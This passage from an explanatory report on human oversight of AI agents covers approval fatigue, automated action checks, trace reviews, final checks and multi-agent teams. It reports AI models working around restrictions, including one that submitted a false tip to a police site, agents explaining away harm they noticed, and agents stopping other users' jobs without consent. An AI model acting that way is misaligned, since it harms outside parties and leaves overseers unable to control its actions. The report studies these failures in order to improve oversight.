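They attribute the poor results with frustrated customers partly to timing, because these handoffs came late in the chat. Workers also put in less effort, sending an average of 8.9 messages after these handoffs and 10.0 after technical ones. The workers may have thought the chat was beyond saving, and they seem to have had little financial reason to try, since the bonus for quality apparently applied only to chats they handled themselves.

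Timing is a plausible explanation, but this comparison doesn't prove it. Every customer in the second row was frustrated, while many in the matched chats probably never were. Frustrated customers give low ratings no matter who helps them or when. An experiment that randomly varied when the handoff happened would show whether timing affects ratings.

Even chats without a handoff had lower ratings, although the agent seems to have solved problems about as often as people did. Some of the drop therefore came from the agent's manner, so earlier handoffs would not fully restore ratings. Newer agents may have better manners. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that over 90 per cent of a newer agent's handoffs were warranted and that it made over 90 per cent of the handoffs it should have. But automated and human raters agreed only about 60 per cent of the time on qualities such as frustration,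 so frustration may be hard to detect early enough to act on.

Security teams face a different balance of errors, because their monitoring software produces huge numbers of mostly harmless alerts and a closed alert may never be checked again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, 225 of them related to the attack. Agents using any of five standard ways of organising their reasoning missed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts.

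The agents often searched for related activity, found nothing and took this as a sign that the alert was harmless. Having an agent review its own decision made the results worse, with one method correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. In contrast, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports 98 per cent accuracy for GPT-5 on one set of alerts when the test supplied the relevant evidence. The main weakness seems to be deciding what evidence to look for and when to stop looking.

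### Thresholds, limits, summaries and practice

Requiring more evidence before the model closes a case can work well. Tsegai and colleagues built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges, with a higher standard for closing an alert than for escalating it. It missed only 3 per cent of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, up from between 8.5 and 14 per cent, but nearly all of these were real attacks and, by a rough calculation, only about a dozen were harmless.

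That balance would not hold in an ordinary company, where attacks are much rarer. At the same error rates, if 10 of 10,000 alerts were attacks, analysts would get more than 100 false alarms along with the real attacks. Almost all the attack alerts in the test came from two detection rules, so the system may also do worse against other kinds of attack.

A threshold that worked on past cases can also fail on later ones. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested a system on real alerts from a large company. The system accepts a set of written instructions for its agent only if they would have missed no threats among 100 past alerts, and otherwise sends everything to people. On later alerts, the instructions again missed no threats in three of four categories, but in the fourth they missed 19 per cent. One of the later sets contained only five threats, so even a perfect result there is weak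 evidence. The researchers propose checking a sample of closed alerts and rewriting the instructions as soon as a missed threat turns up.

The threshold can also change with the person's condition. Mou and colleagues trained a system to refer fewer cases when the expert was likely to be tired. In a test on chest X-rays, it raised a standard measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.79 to 0.84. The experts were simulated, and the researchers deliberately exaggerated their fatigue. They warn that employers could use records of fatigue to monitor staff, and that a system that rarely refers cases may not detect when the expert has recovered.

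A simpler option is to limit the number of referrals. Suppose the hospital allows only 100 of the 200, and the model refers the 100 cases on which it would have made 40 of its 60 errors. If the person makes 15 errors on them, the total is 16 + 20 + 15 = 51. That is 5 more than with 200 referrals to a person who is ready, but 35 fewer than with 200 referrals to a tired one. A limit that keeps the person from tiring therefore reduces errors on average if they would otherwise be that tired on more than one day in eight.

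A limit also requires only that the model rank its cases well, while a threshold needs accurate probabilities. The forecasts in the study by Khaitan and colleagues were much better as rankings than as probabilities. But on a day with 150 dangerous cases, a strict limit leaves 50 of them with the model, so the hospital would need extra staff to call on. Screening programmes already use something similar. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, describes a simulation with a cut-off chosen so that radiologists would discuss as many cases as before. The research on deferral includes mathematical versions of a limit, but these examples don't show how well a limit works with real staff.

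A case summary should help someone new to the case catch up. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) put a language-model agent into a university's security centre, where it gathered evidence on each alert and drafted a report for an analyst. The report presented the evidence as an analyst would and included screenshots so that the reader could check it. Analysts reused the agent's output in more than 90 per cent of their closing reports, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of their time.

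These analysts chose to use the agent, and the time savings are based on their own estimates of how long the work takes by hand. Reusing a report also doesn't show that its conclusion was right. Banstola and colleagues cite an earlier study of 50 real security incidents in which summaries written without human help often left out critical details. A summary can mislead a doctor just as bad advice can, so it should state what the model could not find and link to the original record.

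The benefit of practice on ordinary cases has the least direct evidence. The Taobao workers kept handling ordinary chats, and their ratings on those chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the agent left them more time. Wang and colleagues think that workers who only supervised might step in sooner, but would gradually become less familiar with customers' problems and be worn out by angry customers. The experiment didn't test this, because no group only supervised.

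Practice would at least be easy to try. If the person in the example also took 50 randomly chosen cases from the 800 easy ones, they would make about 1.5 errors and the model would make about one. The person would stay familiar with normal cases, and the hospital could check the model's work by comparing the two sets of answers. It would need to keep doing this for some time, because at an error rate of 2 per cent, a sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of the model's mistakes.

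## The person supervises agents on long tasks

An agent on a long task usually handles difficult cases itself instead of handing them over, so the person has to find out whether anything has gone wrong. A doctor who asks an agent to finish the paperwork for twelve patients may come back to a hundred completed actions, including letters, prescriptions and clinic bookings. Checking them all properly could take as long as doing the paperwork.

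### From the goal to the final check

Supervision can involve six stages, though people often skip some of them:

1. *Goal.* The doctor describes the result and sets limits, such as which records the agent may open.
2. *Plan review.* The agent proposes its steps, and the doctor corrects them before the work starts.
3. *Approval prompts.* The agent pauses before certain actions, such as sending a prescription, and the doctor allows or refuses each one.
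4. *Execution trace.* The agent's steps build up in a record that the doctor can read during or after the work.
5. *Interruption.* The doctor stops the agent and corrects it or takes over.
6. *Final check.* The doctor compares the result with the goal and sends back anything that is wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from software developers, who were early users of agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. According to an automated classifier, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

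Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. The developers worked hard before the agent started, setting limits, drafting plans with it and splitting the work into small pieces. They reviewed the results afterwards but rarely watched the agent while it worked.

Working in small pieces may explain this, since an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft. People who give today's agents longer tasks have more reason to check partway through.

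### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p and the task has n steps. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then:

- chance of no error = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. Its chance over ten steps is about 90 per cent, so it can seem dependable on short tasks and still fail on most long ones. To have a 90 per cent chance over 100 steps, it would need to be about 99.9 per cent reliable at each step.

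In practice, errors are rarely independent. For example, one misread medicine list can cause errors in several later steps. Suppose that errors always come in threes, but still average one per 100 steps. The chance of an error-free 100-step run then rises to about 72 per cent, but every failed run contains at least three errors to correct.

Agents and people also correct some errors along the way. If they immediately correct a share k of all errors, then:

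- chance of no uncorrected error = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − k))ⁿ

Over the same 100 steps, correcting nine in ten errors raises the chance of a clean result from 37 to 90 per cent, and correcting half raises it to 61 per cent. Correcting one in ten raises it only to 40 per cent, so a supervisor who sees every step but catches few errors helps little.

### What people do with approval prompts

People who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

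Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous.

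The testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published counts show how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

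If either the testers or the automated check could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is less than one percentage point more than the automated check would have stopped alone.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for example by working faster.

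Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer whose own database was at risk might have looked more carefully. But people may also take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic didn't report in the announcement how often the automated check blocked safe commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless.

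Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission. Most commands are safe, so a low rejection rate is not a bad sign in itself. People also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many errors they find. But plans come up less often and describe the work in terms the user understands, which probably makes them easier to judge than single commands.

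By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either turned off permission requests at some point or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. Without an automated check, these users may have no check on what the agent does.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. However, a model graded the harm. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

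Careful people may also be prone to approval fatigue. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

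This gap matters because reviewing code doesn't reveal everything an agent did. A command can delete a file or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished program. Similarly, a doctor could read all twelve letters closely and never learn that the agent had cancelled a patient's appointment to make room for a new one.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how many actions they approved. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative of all developers.

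### Why a trace can be reassuring and wrong

A trace should let the person find the step where things went wrong, but it is often too long to read, and a summary may omit the detail that matters. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked for a better format in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, does tasks in a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots.

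In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

The second study compared different summaries of finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is only rough.

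People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price, and a flowchart of its steps doesn't show that error.

The third study tested an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence in the trace. The table compares this interface with the ordinary trace.

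| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the agent's answer | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People who found errors did so faster, but accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed errors were more confident. With only 12 participants, the estimates of these differences are imprecise, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

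Green ticks may explain some of the added confidence. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong. A real system that builds its summary from the agent's record would have the same weakness. For the discharge letters, a tick beside "doses match the drug chart" is useful only if a separate program or a person has checked the doses against the chart.

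### Checking the finished work

The final check is the last chance to catch an error before anyone uses the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people do this check. Each of 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions in two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with an obvious fault and one with a hidden defect.

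Participants could hand in a function only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic behaviour. The functions with a hidden defect passed them but broke a less obvious requirement.

In the first round, participants fixed the hidden defect in 27.8 per cent of cases. They then saw which of their solutions had failed, and in the second round they fixed the defect in 51.4 per cent of cases. Their confidence hardly changed. Across both rounds, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they missed the defect.

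The improvement is encouraging, but part of it probably came from participants learning that the study contained traps. One participant reported checking more thoroughly in the second round for this reason. Developers at work seldom get such prompt and complete feedback.

Laziness doesn't explain most of the failures. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in the 71 cases with a hidden defect:

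| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. The most common failure was checking something that wasn't relevant to the defect. In one task, the function was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

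For a letter, a generic check means reading it through to see whether it sounds right. A relevant check picks out something that could be wrong, such as the new diuretic dose, and compares it with the drug chart. Good checks also take time. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

Knowledge of the subject helped more than experience with agents, which made no clear difference. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but Anthropic's much larger analysis of coding sessions found a similar pattern. When a session ran into trouble, people whom the classifier rated as experts in the task reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, and novices 4 per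 cent.

The extra care people take after seeing an agent fail seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious fault, but in only 1 of 11 when they had one correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is suggestive at best. If it holds up, a good agent is difficult to supervise because people check its work less carefully after each success.

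Developers also use shortcuts that make defects easy to miss. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed the agent had followed its plan. Some trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. These shortcuts save time, and reading every line may be impossible, but passing tests are weak evidence if nobody has asked what the tests leave out. Fixing one fault can also introduce another, so developers felt they had to review the whole result again after each correction.

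### Watching and interrupting

A person can let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. Users seem to do this more as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it approve its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The rate at which people interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent.

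Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but intervene more when something seems unusual. This could be a sensible change of method, or users who have turned off approval prompts may have to interrupt the agent to say what they would once have said at a prompt, because they have fewer pauses in which to correct it. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came in time.

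Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Interrupting the agent works well for the common problems because they develop over several steps and the person can usually undo the results. If the agent starts writing the letters for the wrong ward, the doctor can stop it after the second letter and lose little. But a dangerous command may take only one step. If the doctor notices only after the agent has sent a prescription to the pharmacy, stopping the agent won't recall it.

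To interrupt an agent, someone also has to be watching it. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes when they are using an agent to free themselves for other work.

### A false tip to the police

An incident at Anthropic shows what can happen when nobody catches an action in time. The company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Associated Press article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July 2026, one of these pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

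Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but that was luck and not a result of Anthropic's supervision.

The goal was part of the problem. The model chose its own tasks on random pages, so nobody could have foreseen this particular action and prohibited it. An instruction to fill in forms on real sites but not submit them could have ruled out the whole category, though it may not be enough by itself. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission.

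Reading a trace promptly can limit the damage from an action like this, though it can't undo the action. Someone who found the false tip the same day could have warned the police before a detective spent time on it. The dates don't show how many of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and how many more passed before it told anyone. A company needs both a way to find such actions and a rule for reporting them.

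Anthropic described these cases in its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most of them, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This remedy is blunt, but unlike an instruction, it doesn't depend on the model's compliance or on anyone's attention.

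Few organisations are likely to find such actions quickly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20 per cent of developers reported logging or auditing what their agents did. Without such a record, a company might learn of a mistaken action only when someone outside the company complains.

### When the agent produces more than people can check

Even attentive supervisors have limited time. A doctor with an hour to check 12 letters can spend five minutes on each. If the agent produces 24, the doctor has only two and a half minutes for each, unless the hospital finds another doctor or leaves some letters unread.

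He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this problem at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company measured output as accepted pull requests per engineer, which had roughly doubled by April 2026.

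The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more changes than people did. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. The automated reviews may have already covered the important points, or people may have been approving changes without reading them carefully, as they do with approval prompts.

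Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the number of later fixes. This is evidence that faster work need not be worse. But a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, and defects can go unnoticed for a long time. The company also provided AI tools without usage limits and encouraged experiments, so other firms may do less well.

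More code does not necessarily lead to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Slow review could explain some of the gap between coding and releases, but so could testing, design decisions or a shortage of ideas worth releasing.

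In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write. Half of the respondents said both that agents had reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very mentally demanding. The activity they most often found demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

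### Where to put the checks

People can approve each step, watch and interrupt, or leave routine approval to an automated check. These methods catch different errors, so it makes sense to combine them:

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each step | A few serious actions that are hard to undo | Attention falls as prompts multiply |
| A person watches and interrupts | Misunderstandings that develop slowly | Someone must be watching, and a single step may do the harm |
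| An automated check reviews each step | Large numbers of actions whose danger is visible in the command | False alarms, and errors that look like normal work |

An automated check can also focus the person's attention on the riskier actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the check blocks 89 per cent of the dangerous actions and 2 per cent (an invented figure) of the safe ones. It will stop about 9 dangerous actions and 20 safe ones. A person who reviews only the blocked actions makes about 29 decisions, almost a third of them about dangerous actions. If they had to approve every action, they would make 1,000 decisions, only 1 per cent of them about dangerous actions. With the check, though, about one dangerous action would get through without review.

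The automated check can miss mistakes that only the user would recognize. If a letter recommends blood tests in a month when the doctor wanted them in a week, it still looks normal, whereas any reviewer can see the danger in a command that deletes a whole folder. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Many developers want an agent to check in with them sometimes, but not constantly. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced engineers, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones. The paper also presents a coding agent that uses a developer's past approvals and refusals to learn when to check in. In a small test with an invented cautious developer, the agent checked in at all four points where a language model judged that it should, and at two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, checked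 in at two of the four.

Learning from approvals is risky if people approve things without reading them. An agent that counts every click on "allow" as a sign of trust will ask for approval less and less often, even though the person was never checking. Shukla and colleagues tested their system on invented developers whose decisions followed a consistent pattern. Real approvals would be a less reliable guide, especially late in a session.

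Limits set in advance avoid this problem. A sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can work without touching anything outside, needs no attention while the agent runs. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes also can't contain an action meant to affect the outside world, such as sending a letter.

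For the twelve patients, the hospital could let the agent read the relevant records and draft everything without asking. A separate program could compare every dose with the drug chart. The doctor would then approve the prescriptions and letters in one sitting before anything was sent, starting with the patients whose medicines had changed. Someone would read the log the same day. If the hospital used several agents, it would also have to watch for errors that pass between them. This arrangement doesn't settle whether approving the work makes the doctor legally responsible for the result.

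The hospital should also measure how often doctors catch errors in the drafts. It could occasionally plant an error, such as last month's diuretic dose, and remove it before the letter goes out. If doctors miss most of these errors, the hospital should not count their approval as a safeguard.

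## Groups of several people and several models

Several people and several models can contribute to a discharge letter. The nurse who watched the patient struggle with his pill bottles may use a model to write nursing notes, and the pharmacist may have an agent that checks prescriptions. A larger group has more knowledge and more chances to catch a mistake. But the nurse's observation helps only if the doctor knows to ask for it or the nurse brings it up, and a wrong dose can get past everyone if each assumes somebody else has checked it.

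### Knowing whom to ask, and speaking up

In psychology, a transactive memory system is a group's shared understanding of who knows what and who is responsible for which information. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* explains that groups with a good one find expertise faster and perform better, and suggests that AI could help by keeping track of who knows what. AI can also weaken such a system. According to *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, people who work with AI tend to fall back on brief, task-focused exchanges, so the AI's information may never come up unless someone asks for it.

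In *Human-AI teaming* (2023), Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses treating a simulated patient in teams of four. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, not a pre-trained model. In the better-performing teams, people who had just consulted the ventilator's data were more likely than chance to suggest a new diagnosis or voice a doubt next. People in both better and worse teams were less likely than chance to do either after asking a colleague for information.

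Before the study, Bienefeld and colleagues reasoned that people might find it easier to contradict a colleague by pointing to the AI's data, because they would risk less blame. The results fit this idea but don't establish it, because the study was observational. People may also ask colleagues several questions in a row, which alone would make a new diagnosis less likely to come next.

### What an AI member does to the people

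Some earlier experiments found that people work less well together when an AI joins them. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research, most of which used older kinds of AI. In one experiment, replacing a human teammate with an AI in a video game led to more coordination failures and worse results. The remaining people put in less effort, especially in teams of low or medium skill. In another study, participants thought an AI teammate made it harder to develop a shared understanding of the task. The teammate was really a person, so expectations of AI may cause some of these problems.

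Studies of language models find less change in how much people communicate. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) compared student groups with and without an AI member. The median student sent 10 messages in groups without an AI, 12 with a supportive AI and 11 with a contrarian AI, and these differences could easily be chance. Participation was spread about as evenly among students in all three conditions. In software teams, *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) found no clear link between AI adoption and how often colleagues coordinated, though this evidence is correlational.

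The AI's role in a group may matter more than its presence. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 17 teams of university students work for five weeks with a language-model teammate that chose when to join the chat. In nine randomly chosen teams it challenged quick agreement, and in the other eight it invited quiet members to contribute. Students rated the second, supportive version less helpful throughout. But the teams that worked with it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end, so a teacher who compared the two versions after one week might have picked the wrong one.

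All 17 teams had an AI member, so the experiment can't show whether either version was better than having none. The ratings also describe how students felt they had worked together, not how good their work was.

### Replacing a colleague at Procter & Gamble

Employers may care more about whether one person with a model can do the work of two people. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) tested this in 2024 with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. In a one-day online workshop, participants proposed solutions, such as new products or packaging, to real problems in their own business units.

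The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Everyone assigned the tool first had an hour of training. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or under which conditions. The table shows quality in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI.

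| | Quality | Proposals in the top tenth | Time compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% | – |
| Pair | +0.24 | 9.5% | About the same |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | 16.4% less |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | 12.7% less |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it and used less than half as many person-hours. Adding a colleague to a person with AI roughly doubled the person-hours but raised average quality by only 0.02.

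The AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from another department would have brought. Among people working alone without AI, technical specialists tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared.

A colleague may still be valuable when a company wants one excellent idea rather than a good average. Pairs with AI were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). Everyone had to come up with five ideas and develop one. Pairs without AI were the best at judging their own ideas, choosing the best one about half the time, compared with roughly 37 per cent for people with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that a model's tendency to agree weakens criticism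 that a colleague would have offered. The groups with AI still chose better ideas overall, because they had better ideas to choose from.

These results support giving one person a model instead of a colleague for an early proposal, if the goal is high average quality. They only weakly support halving a department, because the pairs were mostly strangers working together for a day, and the experiment did not follow their ideas through months of development, when colleagues have to coordinate and redo work. It also had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it measured augmentation but not synergy.

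### When nobody owns the whole result

A group can also contain several agents that divide the work among themselves. This creates a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which someone who would act if alone fails to act when others who could do so are present. In 1968, Darley and Latané published research on this effect among bystanders in emergencies.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in teams made up entirely of Claude agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

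Either one agent built the whole program, or a manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people, but the budget covered only 14. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which one to compromise.

Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a single agent, or testing a team on a different task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

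*Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* argues that teams need both role specification, which gives each member a defined task, and role fluidity, which lets members adapt when the situation changes. The coding agents had well-specified roles but little fluidity. Working on separate parts, they were less likely to test the whole program. If they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to explain the harm away or leave it to another agent. Keeping to an assigned task is usually good, though, because an agent that changes other people's work uninvited can also do damage.

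To estimate how much these behaviours explained, Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it:

- share explained = (gap before adjustment − gap after adjustment) / gap before adjustment

Across all five models, the gap fell from 24.1 to 3.9 points, so these behaviours statistically explained 84 per cent of it. However, the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and the language model that identified them in the transcripts already had each program's result. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

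Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, nor did telling each agent that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety. Naming one agent as safety lead and letting it change any part of the program worked better. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with written safety requirements, which seems to have made the agents' decisions more cautious.

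A hospital might reasonably name one person to check the whole discharge process, but this experiment doesn't show that it would work. An agent can read every file without getting tired, whereas a human lead may be off duty or short of time, and colleagues may check less because they know there is a lead. The experiment does give a doctor who supervises several agents a reason to ask whether any of them has tested the complete process, even when the reports on each part are good.

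### One agent each, or one for everyone

The agents in those teams shared goals, but colleagues who each send their own agent may want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The simulated users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table shows results for three of these settings when the separate agents could message each other.

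| Setting and measure | Model | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, % of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Software queue: value of accepted changes, % of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked, % | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3 | 70.5 |
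| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The shared agent honoured this request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The teams failed in different ways on different tasks. In the computing budget task, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group order task, somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent responsible for ordering, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before reading the message.

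A team lead helped with the computing budget, where somebody had to set priorities, but letting only a lead place the group order worked about as well as rerunning the failed attempts. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed attempts, compared with 46 per cent for a plain rerun. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3 per cent, above the shared agent's original score.

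The group's score can also hide conduct that users would object to. In the computing-budget task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it.

These results are a reason to test whether separate agents coordinate in a mixed group before giving one to every member of staff. They don't show that real colleagues would do as badly. Colleagues might phone each other when a booking stalled, but they might also assume that their agents had settled it. A shared agent also has a drawback that the scores don't measure, since everyone must trust it with their requests and accept how it ranks them.

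### Conduct that agents copy

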